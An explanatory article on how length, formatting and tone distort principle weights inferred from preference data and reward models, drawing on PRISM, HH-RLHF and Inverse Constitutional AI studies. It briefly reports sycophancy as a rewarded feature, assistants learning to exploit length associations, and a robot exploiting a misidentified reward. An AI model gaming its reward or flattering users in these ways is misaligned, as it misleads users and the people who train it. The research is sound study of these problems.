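# How length and style distort the principle weights inferred from reward models

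## Reading principle weights from preference data

Developers of AI assistants collect many human choices between pairs of responses and train their systems to produce the kind of response that people choose. A principle weight is a number estimated from these choices that measures how strongly a standard, such as "be honest" or "be thorough", predicts which response people choose. Researchers estimate these weights to find out which standards people favor. The weights are hard to interpret because a response that satisfies a principle often also differs from its rival in length, formatting and tone, and those differences may account for part of the weight.

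Suppose a user asks how to get a coffee stain out of a wool jumper. Response A is 150 words long, with a numbered list of steps, an explanation of why each one matters, and a warning about hot water in bold. Response B recommends cold water and mild soap in one sentence. The user picks A. They may prefer thorough answers, long answers, numbered lists, or some mixture of these, but the recorded label is the same in every case.

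Surface features are properties of a response's form that can change while its content stays the same. The ones at issue are length, lists, headings, bold and italic text, emojis, and tone, such as how assertive or polite a response sounds. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring the "personality" that feedback encourages, tracks several of them, including verbosity, bold and italic text, and politeness. Refusing a request or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief changes the content, so neither is a surface feature, although both affect which response people choose.

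### How people and AI judges produce preference pairs

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking which one the judge preferred. The judge is often a person. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, write their own prompts and vote between two models' answers. HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, contains crowdworkers' comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, includes 648 comparisons, each labeled by four people.

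Some projects collect ratings and derive preference pairs from them afterwards. PRISM is a public dataset of this kind. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalyses the conversations of 1,396 PRISM participants in 35 countries. Up to four language models answered each participant's opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Any two answers with different ratings form a preference pair.

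A language model can also act as the judge. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers kept human labels for helpfulness but gave the harmlessness comparisons to a "feedback model", which applied written principles to pick a response in a multiple-choice format. They then trained one preference model on both kinds of labels. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) calls the short list of principles in the judge's prompt the "constitution" and examines whether a single very general principle could replace it. Human labels come with no such list, so researchers have to infer the principles behind them.

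### The Bradley-Terry model

A reward model (many papers say "preference model") converts preference pairs into a score for any single response. Developers typically take a language model, add an output layer that produces one number, r, and train the whole on the pairs. The Bradley-Terry model links the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

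When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A scores one point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, its chance is 88%. Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the log-odds of the choice, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from a more general log-odds score for each pair of responses, which includes the Bradley-Terry difference as a special case. Because the Bradley-Terry model assigns each response a single number, it cannot represent a circular preference in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The zero point of its scale is also arbitrary, since adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

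After building the reward model, developers use reinforcement learning to train an assistant toward responses that score highly. The assistant learns to produce more of whatever raises the score, r. That score is a single number, with no breakdown into thoroughness, accuracy or length.

### From principle scores to principle weights

To get a breakdown, researchers replace the single score with a weighted sum of principle scores, which measure how well a response satisfies each principle. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, give a clear version of the recipe. They sampled 20,000 data points from HH-RLHF and had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, grade each response from 1 to 10 on thirteen qualities, such as whether it was factually correct or provided enough detail. They added the response's length as a fourteenth feature. Next they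 rescaled every feature to mean 0 and variance 1, subtracted one response's scores from the other's, and fitted a logistic regression to the human choices:

log-odds(A preferred to B) = w₁·(s₁(A) − s₁(B)) + w₂·(s₂(A) − s₂(B)) + …

Here s₁(A) is response A's score on the first principle and w₁ is that principle's weight. "Enough detail" received a weight of 0.235. If a response scores one standard deviation higher than its rival on detail and ties on everything else, its odds of being preferred are multiplied by e^0.235, or about 1.26. This raises its chance of being preferred from 50% to roughly 56%.

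In one of their printed examples, the question is what one can create with Java programming. One response is a full sentence that describes Java as a language for building computer applications; the other is the single word "Robots". The longer response leads by 0.70 on helpfulness, 0.99 on detail, 2.26 on factuality and 2.36 on attention to context, and the two tie on readability. Multiplying each lead by its weight and summing gives 0.93, which corresponds to a 72% chance for the longer response. Factuality contributes almost half of that sum. But the longer response also has sixteen words to the other's one, and length has a positive weight of its own (0.101). The regression therefore has to divide the credit between length and the qualities that increase with it, and it can divide that credit wrongly.

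The weights also depend on who does the scoring. Go and colleagues repeated the fit with scores from Flan-T5-XL, a smaller open model, using the same qualities and the same grading prompts:

| Principle score | Weight with GPT-3.5 as scorer | Weight with Flan-T5-XL as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Provides enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Is factually correct | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Is helpful | 0.246 | 0.037 |
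| Takes the user's context into account | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Is easy to read and not too technical | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Length | 0.101 | 0.075 |

The weights on detail and factuality barely change between the two columns, but the weight on readability changes sign. A reader would conclude from the left-hand column alone that HH-RLHF rewards readable answers, and from the right-hand column alone that it penalizes them.

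### Where the scores come from

A surface feature such as tone can distort human scores for a principle before anyone fits a weight to them. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark ten types of error in model outputs and asked a different group to rate the same outputs for overall quality. Because the quality ratings ran from 1 to 5, they fitted the weights with a linear regression, of a type that shrinks weak weights to zero. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. But when the researchers checked a subset of the outputs themselves, they found that the crowdworkers had missed more factual errors in responses with an assertive tone.

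Votes from a language model cost less and can cover more data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs on 23 features. Each vote was +1, 0 or −1, depending on which response showed more of the feature. A Bayesian logistic regression on those votes predicted 71.3% of unseen human choices, against about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features.

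That finding shows that an inferred weight depends heavily on how the score is defined. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) revisited the question with a grader that also considers whether the user's claim is valid, and applied it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A score that doesn't distinguish deserved agreement from flattery produces a single weight for both.

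Text formulas are even cheaper, and anyone can reproduce them exactly, but they may not measure the principle at all. Chen and colleagues wrote formulas for seven attributes that PRISM participants had rated for importance. The factuality formula counted numbers and capitalized words inside sentences, and the safety formula counted phrases of caution. The researchers then compared the formulas' scores with participants' ratings of the responses they had chosen. The formulas for coherence and for multiple viewpoints were modestly associated with the matching ratings (standardized associations of 0.09 and 0.08). The factuality formula had almost no association with perceived factuality (0.01), whereas response length had an association of 0.09.

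The choice of measurement also changed the study's conclusion. In an exploratory comparison, participants who said an attribute mattered more to them gave no extra weight, on average, to that attribute as measured by its formula. They did give higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on it. A researcher using only the formulas would have concluded that people's stated priorities are unrelated to what they reward.

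All of these approaches start with a list of features. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired responses, then estimates how each difference predicts the choice.

Whichever source supplies the scores, a principle weight describes a fitted model, not necessarily the cause of anyone's choice. The user with the stained jumper may have picked response A only for its warning about hot water, but the pair would still push the thoroughness weight up. Movva and colleagues make the same reservation about their own features, and add that a model can learn a feature even if it doesn't cause choices. The weights still matter in practice, because a reward model trained on the same pairs can pick up the same association, and an assistant can then learn to exploit it.

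### Inverse Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI uses written principles to produce preference labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from existing labels and searches for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the labels as possible.

A language model first looks at one pair of responses at a time, along with the preference label, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Many proposals are near-duplicates, so the algorithm groups them by similarity of meaning and keeps one at random from each group. A language model then tests each remaining principle on every pair, recording whether it favours the first response, favours the second or does not apply. The algorithm discards principles that apply to too few pairs (under 10% by default), ranks the rest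 by correct minus incorrect votes, and keeps the top few as the constitution. To check the constitution, the researchers give it to a language model and count how many held-out labels the model reproduces.

The first step matters a lot because later steps only filter the proposals. Henneking and Beger (2025) found in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* that many proposals fit only the example that prompted them. One was that the judge should prefer the response that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce.

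Findeis and colleagues also used the test step to audit datasets for particular biases, with principles about form. On PRISM, a principle favouring responses that are "overly lengthy" applied to 97% of pairs and matched the human choice in 58% of those. A principle favouring numbered lists applied to 18% of pairs and matched in 72% of those. These figures are not weights, because the algorithm tests each principle separately. If a numbered list tends to accompany a more thorough answer, the list principle still gets full credit for the win. The paper says that its principles correlate with the labels and that the annotators may never have used them.

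Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, examined how well such a list explains a dataset. Using PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena with six language models, they separated the discovery of principles from the rule that turns them into a decision. They held the principles fixed and compared a language model that reads the whole constitution and picks a response with a simple majority vote over the separate principles. The two rules agreed on 73.4% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. On more than a quarter of the pairs, then, the predicted winner depended on how much each principle counts when principles conflict, which the constitution doesn't specify. A set of principle weights is one way to specify this.

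Models did not always interpret the same principle in the same way. When two different models both judged that a principle applied to a pair of responses, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2% of the time, compared with 80.5% for repeated runs of one model. Different constitutions could also predict preferences about equally well. On PRISM, constitutions produced by two models reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of the test labels, but one focused on empathy and relationships and the other on practical advice and inviting the user to say more.

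Without refinement, principle discovery often produced narrow principles about surface form. On AlpacaEval, the selected list included principles favouring bullet points, more specific hashtags and the absence of unnecessary spacing. Clifford and colleagues then filtered out weak candidates early and had a model rewrite marginal ones using cases where they failed. Agreement between the language-model judge and the majority vote rose to 78.4%, and most of the new principles concerned content. One of the first ten still favoured bullet points and numbered steps. In a majority vote, it counts as much as the principle about correct and complete information.

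## How a principle's weight absorbs length and style

A regression on several features divides the credit for each win among them. It does this correctly only if it includes every feature that affects the choice, the scores measure those features accurately, and the data contain enough pairs in which the features favor different responses. Length can violate all three conditions, and small numerical examples show how this affects the weights.

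The examples share one setup. T is response A's lead over response B in thoroughness and L is its lead in length, each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.6. If both follow a normal distribution, the more thorough response is also the longer one in about 70% of pairs. The strength of a person's preference for A is

U = w_T·T + w_L·L + noise

where w_T and w_L are the true weights. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a researcher can observe U directly, fits an ordinary linear regression and has unlimited data, so that chance plays no part in the errors. Real labels record only the winner, which adds a complication of its own.

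### Leaving length out

Suppose people reward length far more than thoroughness, with true weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the researcher regresses U on thoroughness alone. Because the correlation is 0.6, a response that leads by one unit in thoroughness leads by 0.6 units in length on average. The fitted weight picks up both effects:

fitted weight = w_T + r·w_L = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68

The extra 0.48 is omitted-variable bias, and it makes thoroughness look more than three times as important as it is. The bias disappears only if the omitted feature is uncorrelated with the principle score or has no effect on the choice.

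Leaving length out of the regression can also reverse the sign of a principle's weight. Suppose the principle is conciseness instead of thoroughness, with a correlation of −0.6 with length, and the true weights are still 0.2 for the principle and 0.8 for length. The fitted weight is then 0.2 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.28, so people who like concise answers appear to dislike them. Even when the regression includes length, if it omits lists and bold text, the weight on thoroughness can still include the appeal of the formatting.

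### Measuring the principle with error

Including length solves the problem only if the principle score is accurate. Suppose now that people care about thoroughness alone, with true weights of 0.8 on thoroughness and 0 on length. The researcher includes both features but has only a noisy thoroughness score, S = T + error, where the error is random and has variance 0.5. The fitted weights a (on the score) and b (on length) must reproduce the covariance of each predictor with U:

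1.5a + 0.6b = 0.8

0.6a + b = 0.48

The solution is a ≈ 0.45 and b ≈ 0.21. The regression reports a preference for length that nobody has. Length earns this weight because it carries information about true thoroughness that the noisy score has lost. The noisier the score, the more weight moves across:

| Variance of the error in the score | Weight on the thoroughness score | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
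| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise on hot days. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the link between them. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt left a partial correlation of 0.33, down from 0.49, and 92% of 10,000 simulations produced a false link. Larger samples make a false finding more likely because they give the regression more power to detect the leftover association. Preference datasets often contain tens of thousands of pairs, so a length weight can be highly significant and still be an artifact.

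Westfall and Yarkoni also found that false positives were most common at moderate levels of measurement accuracy. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) traced that pattern to an assumption that both predictors are equally inaccurate. When one predictor has no measurement error, a worse measure of the other always leaves more bias. Preference data are close to this case, because a program can count words exactly while scores for thoroughness and honesty depend on someone's judgment. Random error in the principle scores therefore tends to shift credit toward length and formatting. A score as weak as Chen and colleagues' factuality formula would shift nearly all of the credit for factuality to whatever correlates with it.

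### Judges whose scores rise with length

Errors in a principle score need not be random. A judge may give a longer response a higher thoroughness score even when the extra words add nothing. Suppose the judge's score is S = T + 0.5L, and people's true weights are 0.8 on thoroughness and 0.2 on length. Substituting T = S − 0.5L into the equation for U gives

U = 0.8·S + (0.2 − 0.8 × 0.5)·L + noise = 0.8·S − 0.2·L + noise

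The weight on the score is correct, but the weight on length is negative, so people who mildly like length appear to dislike it. The negative weight cancels the effect of length already included in the thoroughness score. If the researcher leaves length out, the score's weight includes the effect of length. For people who care only about length (a weight of 0 on thoroughness and 1 on length), the judge's score would receive a weight of 0.81 per standard deviation, compared with 0.6 for an accurate score.

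Some language-model judges reward added words. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared 50 responses with expanded versions that were mostly filler. On a scale where zero means no preference for the expansion, three of the judges scored between 0.24 and 0.44. The same judges picked the complete answer over a truncated one in 88% to 100% of 25 further pairs, so they also responded to real completeness. The judges were making overall choices between two responses, and a judge asked to score thoroughness alone might be more or less affected by added words.

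A correlation between score and length is weak evidence of a length bias. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had language models answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then grade one another's answers against a scoring guide. Within a question, length and score had a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7, but longer answers also tended to be more complete, and comparisons across writers showed no reward for length itself. These judges usually had an official answer to check against, which judges scoring responses to everyday prompts rarely have. When Lin removed both the grading criteria and the official answer, agreement between judges fell and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks.

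Scores on different principles can also affect one another through what psychologists call the "halo effect", in which one impression influences a rater's judgment of other qualities. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges assess one criterion at a time to reduce this. Length can still directly affect each score, however, because the judge sees the whole response every time.

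### Three causal diagrams

The regression that omitted length gave thoroughness a weight of 0.68, and one that included length would have given it 0.2. Whether 0.68 is an error depends on why thorough responses are longer. A diagram with arrows from cause to effect can show the possible explanations.

Length is a confounder when it raises both a response's thoroughness and its chance of winning. This could happen if a developer tells a model to write long answers and the extra space leads it to add detail. Thoroughness also has its own effect on preference, which is 0.2 here, and the regression has to include length to estimate it correctly.

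If length is a mediator, thoroughness affects preference both directly and by making responses longer. For example, a model needs more words to explain each step of removing a coffee stain. In this case, 0.68 is the true total effect of making a response one unit more thorough, and 0.48 of it operates through length. Including length in the regression removes that part and leaves the direct effect, 0.2.

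The two diagrams can produce identical data. Zoh and colleagues point out that reversing the arrow leaves the correlations among the variables unchanged, and that researchers use the same statistical test in both cases. Researchers therefore can't choose between 0.2 and 0.68 by running a regression on the preference pairs alone. They also need to know how the responses were produced and decide which causal effect should count as the weight.

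Length can serve as a cue for quality when people lack the time or knowledge to check a response. They don't want length for its own sake, but longer responses seem more thorough to them, and they prefer responses that seem thorough. Suppose they perceive thoroughness as T + 0.5L, where T is actual thoroughness and L is length, and give that perception a weight of 0.8. A regression with an accurate outside measure of thoroughness would assign 0.8 to thoroughness and 0.4 to length. If the researcher instead uses the same people's thoroughness ratings, the weights become 0.8 and 0, because the ratings already include the effect of length. An assertive tone may have been a similar cue for the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues.

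Several of these arrows can be present in the same dataset. A long answer may contain more useful detail, look more careful than it is, and appeal to some readers just because it is long.

### Why logistic weights change without confounding

Researchers often add length to a regression and treat the change in a principle's weight as the amount of confounding. This works in linear regression, but in logistic regression the weight can also change for a reason other than confounding.

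The following probabilities, taken from a simulated table by Karlson, Popham and Holm (2021), in *Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits*, show how. Read them as the chance that a response wins, and suppose that more thorough responses are equally common in both rows:

| | Less thorough | More thorough | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter than its rival | 20% | 40% | 2.67 |
| Longer than its rival | 90% | 96% | 2.67 |
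| Both groups combined, half each | 55% | 68% | 1.74 |

Thoroughness multiplies the odds of winning by 2.67 in each row, but by only 1.74 when a researcher pools the rows. A logistic weight is the logarithm of the odds ratio, so the weight on thoroughness rises from 0.55 to 0.98 when length enters the regression. Length is not a confounder here, because it is unrelated to thoroughness. *Making apples from oranges* notes that odds ratios behave this way even in an ideal randomized trial.

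Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, explains the shift as a change of scale. A logistic model doesn't estimate how much random variation lies behind the choices; it fixes that variance at 3.29. When researchers leave out a feature that matters, its influence becomes part of the random variation, and every weight shrinks so that the total variation still fits the fixed value. Applied to the example of omitted length, her formula turns 0.68 into

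0.68 × √(3.29 / (3.29 + 0.8² × 0.64)) ≈ 0.64

The 0.64 inside the root is 1 − 0.6², the share of length's variance that thoroughness doesn't predict. So omitting length biases the logistic weight upward, and the change of scale shifts it downward by a smaller amount.

Average marginal effects are easier to compare across models. For each pair, a researcher multiplies the weight by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of winning. This gives the rate at which p changes with the principle score, and the researcher averages that rate over all pairs. In one of Mood's simulations, adding an unrelated feature raised a logistic weight from 0.626 to 1.005 but changed the average marginal effect only from 0.143 to 0.142. In the table above, thoroughness adds 20 percentage points in one row and 6 in the other. The average is 13, which equals the difference between 55% and 68%.

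The average marginal effect still changes if the added feature is correlated with the principle score, which is the change researchers want to see. Logistic weights also remain useful within a single model, since the change of scale affects them all in the same proportion. Adding a relevant feature pushes the other weights away from zero, so if the thoroughness weight shrinks toward zero when length is added, thoroughness and length must be related. The drop then, if anything, understates how much their credit overlaps.

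### Overlap and the precision of the weights

Even with the right features and perfect scores, a regression needs pairs that separate the features. A regression that includes length estimates the thoroughness weight from the part of thoroughness that length doesn't predict. That part has a variance of 1 − r², where r is the correlation between them. Correlation therefore multiplies the sampling variance of the weight by

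1 / (1 − r²)

This factor is 1.56 at a correlation of 0.6 and 5.26 at 0.9. A researcher needs that many times as many pairs to reach the precision that uncorrelated features would give. Suppose the standard error of a thoroughness weight of 0.2 would be 0.05 without any correlation. At 0.6 it grows to about 0.06. At 0.9 it is about 0.11, and the weight is no longer clearly different from zero. (The formula is exact for linear regression and approximate for logistic regression.)

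The errors in the two weights also tend to offset each other. A sample that overstates the weight on thoroughness usually understates the weight on length, so their sum stays close to its true value. A model can therefore predict new pairs of the same kind well even when the individual weights are far off.

If T equals L in every pair, their correlation is exactly 1, and weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give the same predictions as weights of 0.8 and 0.2, or of 1 and 0. The weights are then not identified, and collecting more pairs of the same sort will never help. Logistic regression shares this limit with linear regression (Gelman, Hill and Vehtari, 2020, *Regression and Other Stories*). At a correlation of 0.9 the weights are only weakly identified, which means that enough data would reveal them but a realistic dataset may be too small. Software can hide this difference, because a regression that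 penalizes large squared weights will report 0.5 and 0.5 for two identical features, even though the even split comes from the penalty.

Gelman and colleagues describe another failure, called separation, which occurs when a feature predicts the outcome perfectly. In a 1964 pre-election poll, none of the 87 Black respondents supported the Republican candidate, so the best-fitting weight for that group was minus infinity. The software stopped at −16.83 with a standard error of 420. The best-fitting weight for a rare surface feature in preference data can also be infinite if the response that has it happens to win every time. The usual remedy is a prior assumption that extreme weights are unlikely.

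Correlation only summarizes overlap, which means that the data contain all combinations of features. A dataset might have a moderate correlation between length and thoroughness and still contain no thorough response under 100 words. The regression would still produce a prediction for such a response by extending the straight line fitted to longer responses.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) extends the idea to reward models in general. Its measure, "connectivity", is low when two scoring functions can agree closely on the training pairs and still differ on the responses that matter later. For a linear reward model, connectivity equals the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of the features. With two standardized features whose correlation is r, that eigenvalue is 1 − r, which is 0.4 at a correlation of 0.6 and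 0.1 at 0.9. In the paper's synthetic experiments, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

They also trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a broad collection of responses scored by a language model. The model trained on HH-RLHF separated responses by wider margins than the one trained on SHP, another preference dataset, but its connectivity to the test data was less than a quarter of the SHP model's, and its accuracy was lower (74.0% against 78.4%). The datasets also differ in subject matter, so this comparison can't isolate the cause, but the ordering fits the theory.

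### Accurate predictions from the wrong features

Tests on held-out pairs usually miss these problems, because those pairs contain the same correlations as the training pairs. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the consequences in simulated robots. They use "reward misidentification" for a learned reward that predicts held-out preferences accurately but leads to poor behavior when a system optimizes it.

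In one experiment, a robot had to bring a spoon of food to a person's mouth. Its reward model predicted 97.6% of test preferences correctly, but the robot succeeded in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. In the training examples the spoon almost always approached from the front, so the model learned to reward a smaller signed distance to the mouth. That distance keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head. When the food itself was omitted from what the reward model could observe, the model put too much weight on the remaining features, and success fell to 4% because the robot reached the mouth but spilled the food.

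Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out what a reward model needs in order to avoid such errors with text. They treat each prompt and pair of responses as a treatment, as in a medical trial, and ask what a person would have chosen had the responses been different. Besides the basic requirement that the recorded label is the person's actual choice for that pair, they make three assumptions:

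- **Unconfoundedness:** no hidden characteristic of the people affects both which pairs they see and which responses they prefer. Medical experts violate this if they ask specialized questions, receive detailed answers full of jargon, and also like such answers more than other people do.
- **Latent sufficiency:** a set of underlying features, such as accuracy, style and length, captures everything about the texts that affects the choice.
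- **Latent positivity:** every combination of those features has some chance of appearing in the data. This is the overlap condition, applied to features because almost every text is unique.

Their "unconfoundedness" assumption concerns who judges the responses. Length is a property of the responses themselves, so leaving it out of a regression violates their latent sufficiency assumption instead, and a strong correlation between length and thoroughness weakens latent positivity. The assumptions are sufficient for recovering causal effects but not strictly necessary; data from several different settings can sometimes compensate when one fails.

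To measure the effect of weak overlap, the researchers created artificial labels from a known reward that gave one quarter of the weight to UltraFeedback's truthfulness score and three quarters to its instruction-following score. They then selected four training sets of 15,000 pairs that differed in how strongly the two score differences were correlated. They trained the reward models on only the text and the labels. They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set, and on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better (a correlation of −0.8).

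| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

From the top row to the bottom, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points on similar pairs but by 6.7 points on reversed pairs. The reversed pairs were harder from the start, probably because the two qualities partly cancel and leave a smaller margin, so the decline down the column is more informative than the gap within any one row. In the full UltraFeedback dataset, the correlation between the two qualities is 0.63, close to the value in the third row.

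The paper explains the decline with a formula for the share of pairs in which the two features favor different responses. If the differences follow a normal distribution with correlation r, that share is 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π, which is 50% at a correlation of 0, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. Only these pairs show directly which feature counts more, and at 0.9 a set of 15,000 would contain about 2,150 of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the loss of accuracy as a statistical problem that unlimited data could in principle solve, which makes it a case of weak identification. The experiment varied two qualities of content, so it doesn't measure the effect of length, but the same arithmetic applies to thoroughness and length. The correlation between length and perceived quality varies across feedback datasets.

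A second experiment removed the overlap completely in one condition. HH-RLHF uses different prompts for its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so the type of prompt indicates which objective the judge was applying. The researchers added artificial labels for the missing combinations of prompt type and objective, varied how often the two matched in the training data, and tested three reward model designs on mismatched examples. With 90% matching, a standard design reached 55.9% accuracy, and a design trained to ignore prompt type reached 58.9%. With 100% matching, they scored 54.9% and 53.5%, and the training data contained no mismatched examples from which the second design could learn to ignore prompt type.

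## What feedback datasets show about length, formatting and tone

In several large collections of human feedback, people tend to choose longer responses and responses with lists and headings. The strength of this preference varies with the dataset, the request and the person. For tone, the direction of the preference also differs between datasets.

### Length in the PRISM ratings

Each PRISM participant rated several answers to the same opening prompt, so researchers can compare responses while controlling for differences between prompts and in how generously people rate. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these responses, which came from 21 models in late 2023 and had a median length of 57 words. In a typical conversation, the highest and lowest ratings were 52 points apart on the 100-point scale.

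The researchers computed twelve features from each response. Seven were the text formulas for attributes that participants had rated for importance. The other five described properties that the survey had not asked about: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusals or disclaimers such as "as an AI". They then fitted a linear regression:

rating = conversation effect + model effect + position effect + w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + noise

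The conversation effect absorbs everything that the responses in one conversation share. The model effect absorbs each model's average advantage, so a model that is both wordy and well liked does not by itself raise the weight on length. The position effect does the same for the place where a response appeared on the screen. Each weight gives the change in rating that goes with one standard deviation of a feature:

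| Feature | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.69 |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 |
| Coherence | 1.58 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.19 |
| Validation phrases | 0.09 |
| Caution markers | 0.05 |
| Informational density | −0.51 |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | −2.14 |

Length has the largest weight, with a standard error of only 0.31. The regression uses the logarithm of the word count, so going from 30 words to 60 counts as much as going from 60 to 120.

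The weight on length can still include credit for better content, because none of the twelve features measures an answer's accuracy or completeness. The relevance formula measures only how similar a response's text is to the prompt.

Model and position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven formulas raised this to 22.6%, adding the five other features instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding both raised it to 25.6%. The separate gains sum to 6.7 points, close to the joint gain of 6.1, so the two sets of features mostly explain different variation. But most of the formulas track their principles poorly, so this doesn't show that principles and length are nearly independent in PRISM. An accurate measure of factuality could overlap with length much more.

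The weight on length also depended on the request. It rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length, and it was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in those about topics the participant chose. Longer prompts and controversial topics may need longer answers, in which case part of the weight reflects what a good answer requires.

### Two answers from the same model

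In later turns of the conversation, participants rated two samples from a single model, and the weight on length was 1.84, a third of its value in the opening turn.

The opening-turn regression had already removed each model's average advantage, so that advantage does not explain the other two thirds. But the regression had not removed advantages that appear only on certain prompts. For example, a model might write at length only on subjects it handles well, where its answers might be both longer and better than other models'. Comparing two samples from one model largely eliminates this kind of confounding.

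However, the other weights also shrank in later turns. Relevance went from 3.69 to 1.12, coherence from 1.58 to 0.83, and refusal language from −2.14 to −0.81. The weight on length was 1.5 times the weight on relevance in the opening turn and 1.6 times in later turns. A confounder that affected only length would have reduced its weight more than the others. A general cause fits the pattern better. Two samples from one model are probably more alike than answers from different models, which leaves less for any feature to predict.

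These pairs came from later in the conversation as well as from a single model, so the figure of 1.84 is not a corrected version of 5.56. It does show that length weakly predicts ratings when the model is the same. Using all the opening-turn weights together, Chen and colleagues identified the preferred sample in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, against 50% by chance.

### Longer answers seem more factual

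Participants' ratings of how factual their chosen response seemed followed length more closely than informational density, the formula used to estimate factuality from the text. The difference was larger when the researchers used the chosen response's own features instead of how much they exceeded those of the alternatives. Perceived factuality then had a standardized association of 0.16 with length and 0.00 with informational density. Length was also the feature most strongly associated with seeming to cover several viewpoints (0.15).

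Participants may have treated length as a sign of factual content, or longer answers may have contained more facts. The density measure can't distinguish these explanations because it counts numbers and capitalized words per 100 words, so a response with twice as many facts and twice as many words has the same density. People who valued the total amount of information would also produce this result.

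People's stated reasons for their choices give little information about length. After each conversation, participants rated how much each of seven attributes had mattered in their choice. These ratings had a standardized association of 0.55 with how well the chosen response seemed to perform on the same attribute, but only 0.03 with how much longer it was than the alternatives. Length was not one of the seven attributes, so participants could credit a long answer only for being factual, helpful or something else on the list.

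In written comments, about 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked for shorter ones. Both shares are probably too low, because the text-matching rules used to find these requests missed most of them. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, and this held when the researchers counted only earlier conversations. By extrapolation, someone who asked for shorter answers every time would give length a weight of about zero. The relative importance participants gave to the seven attributes did not detectably predict how much they rewarded length.

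Participants therefore differ in how they weigh length, which the average weight does not show. Adjusted for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between participants. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants reward shorter answers when the other features are equal. With a median of six conversations per person, there is too little data to identify who those participants are.

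### Finding formatting preferences without a list of features

Chen and colleagues had to choose their features in advance. The network that Movva and colleagues use to discover features is a sparse autoencoder, which describes its input with only a few active features. They applied it to seven datasets in three steps:

1. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. The autoencoder learned to reconstruct this difference from 32 features, with about four active for any pair. The limit pushes each feature to capture one recurring difference between responses.
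2. A language model read five pairs with high values of a feature and wrote a short description, such as "uses emojis". A second model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the feature only if the two sets of values were significantly correlated.
3. A logistic regression predicted people's choices from one feature at a time, along with the difference in word count.

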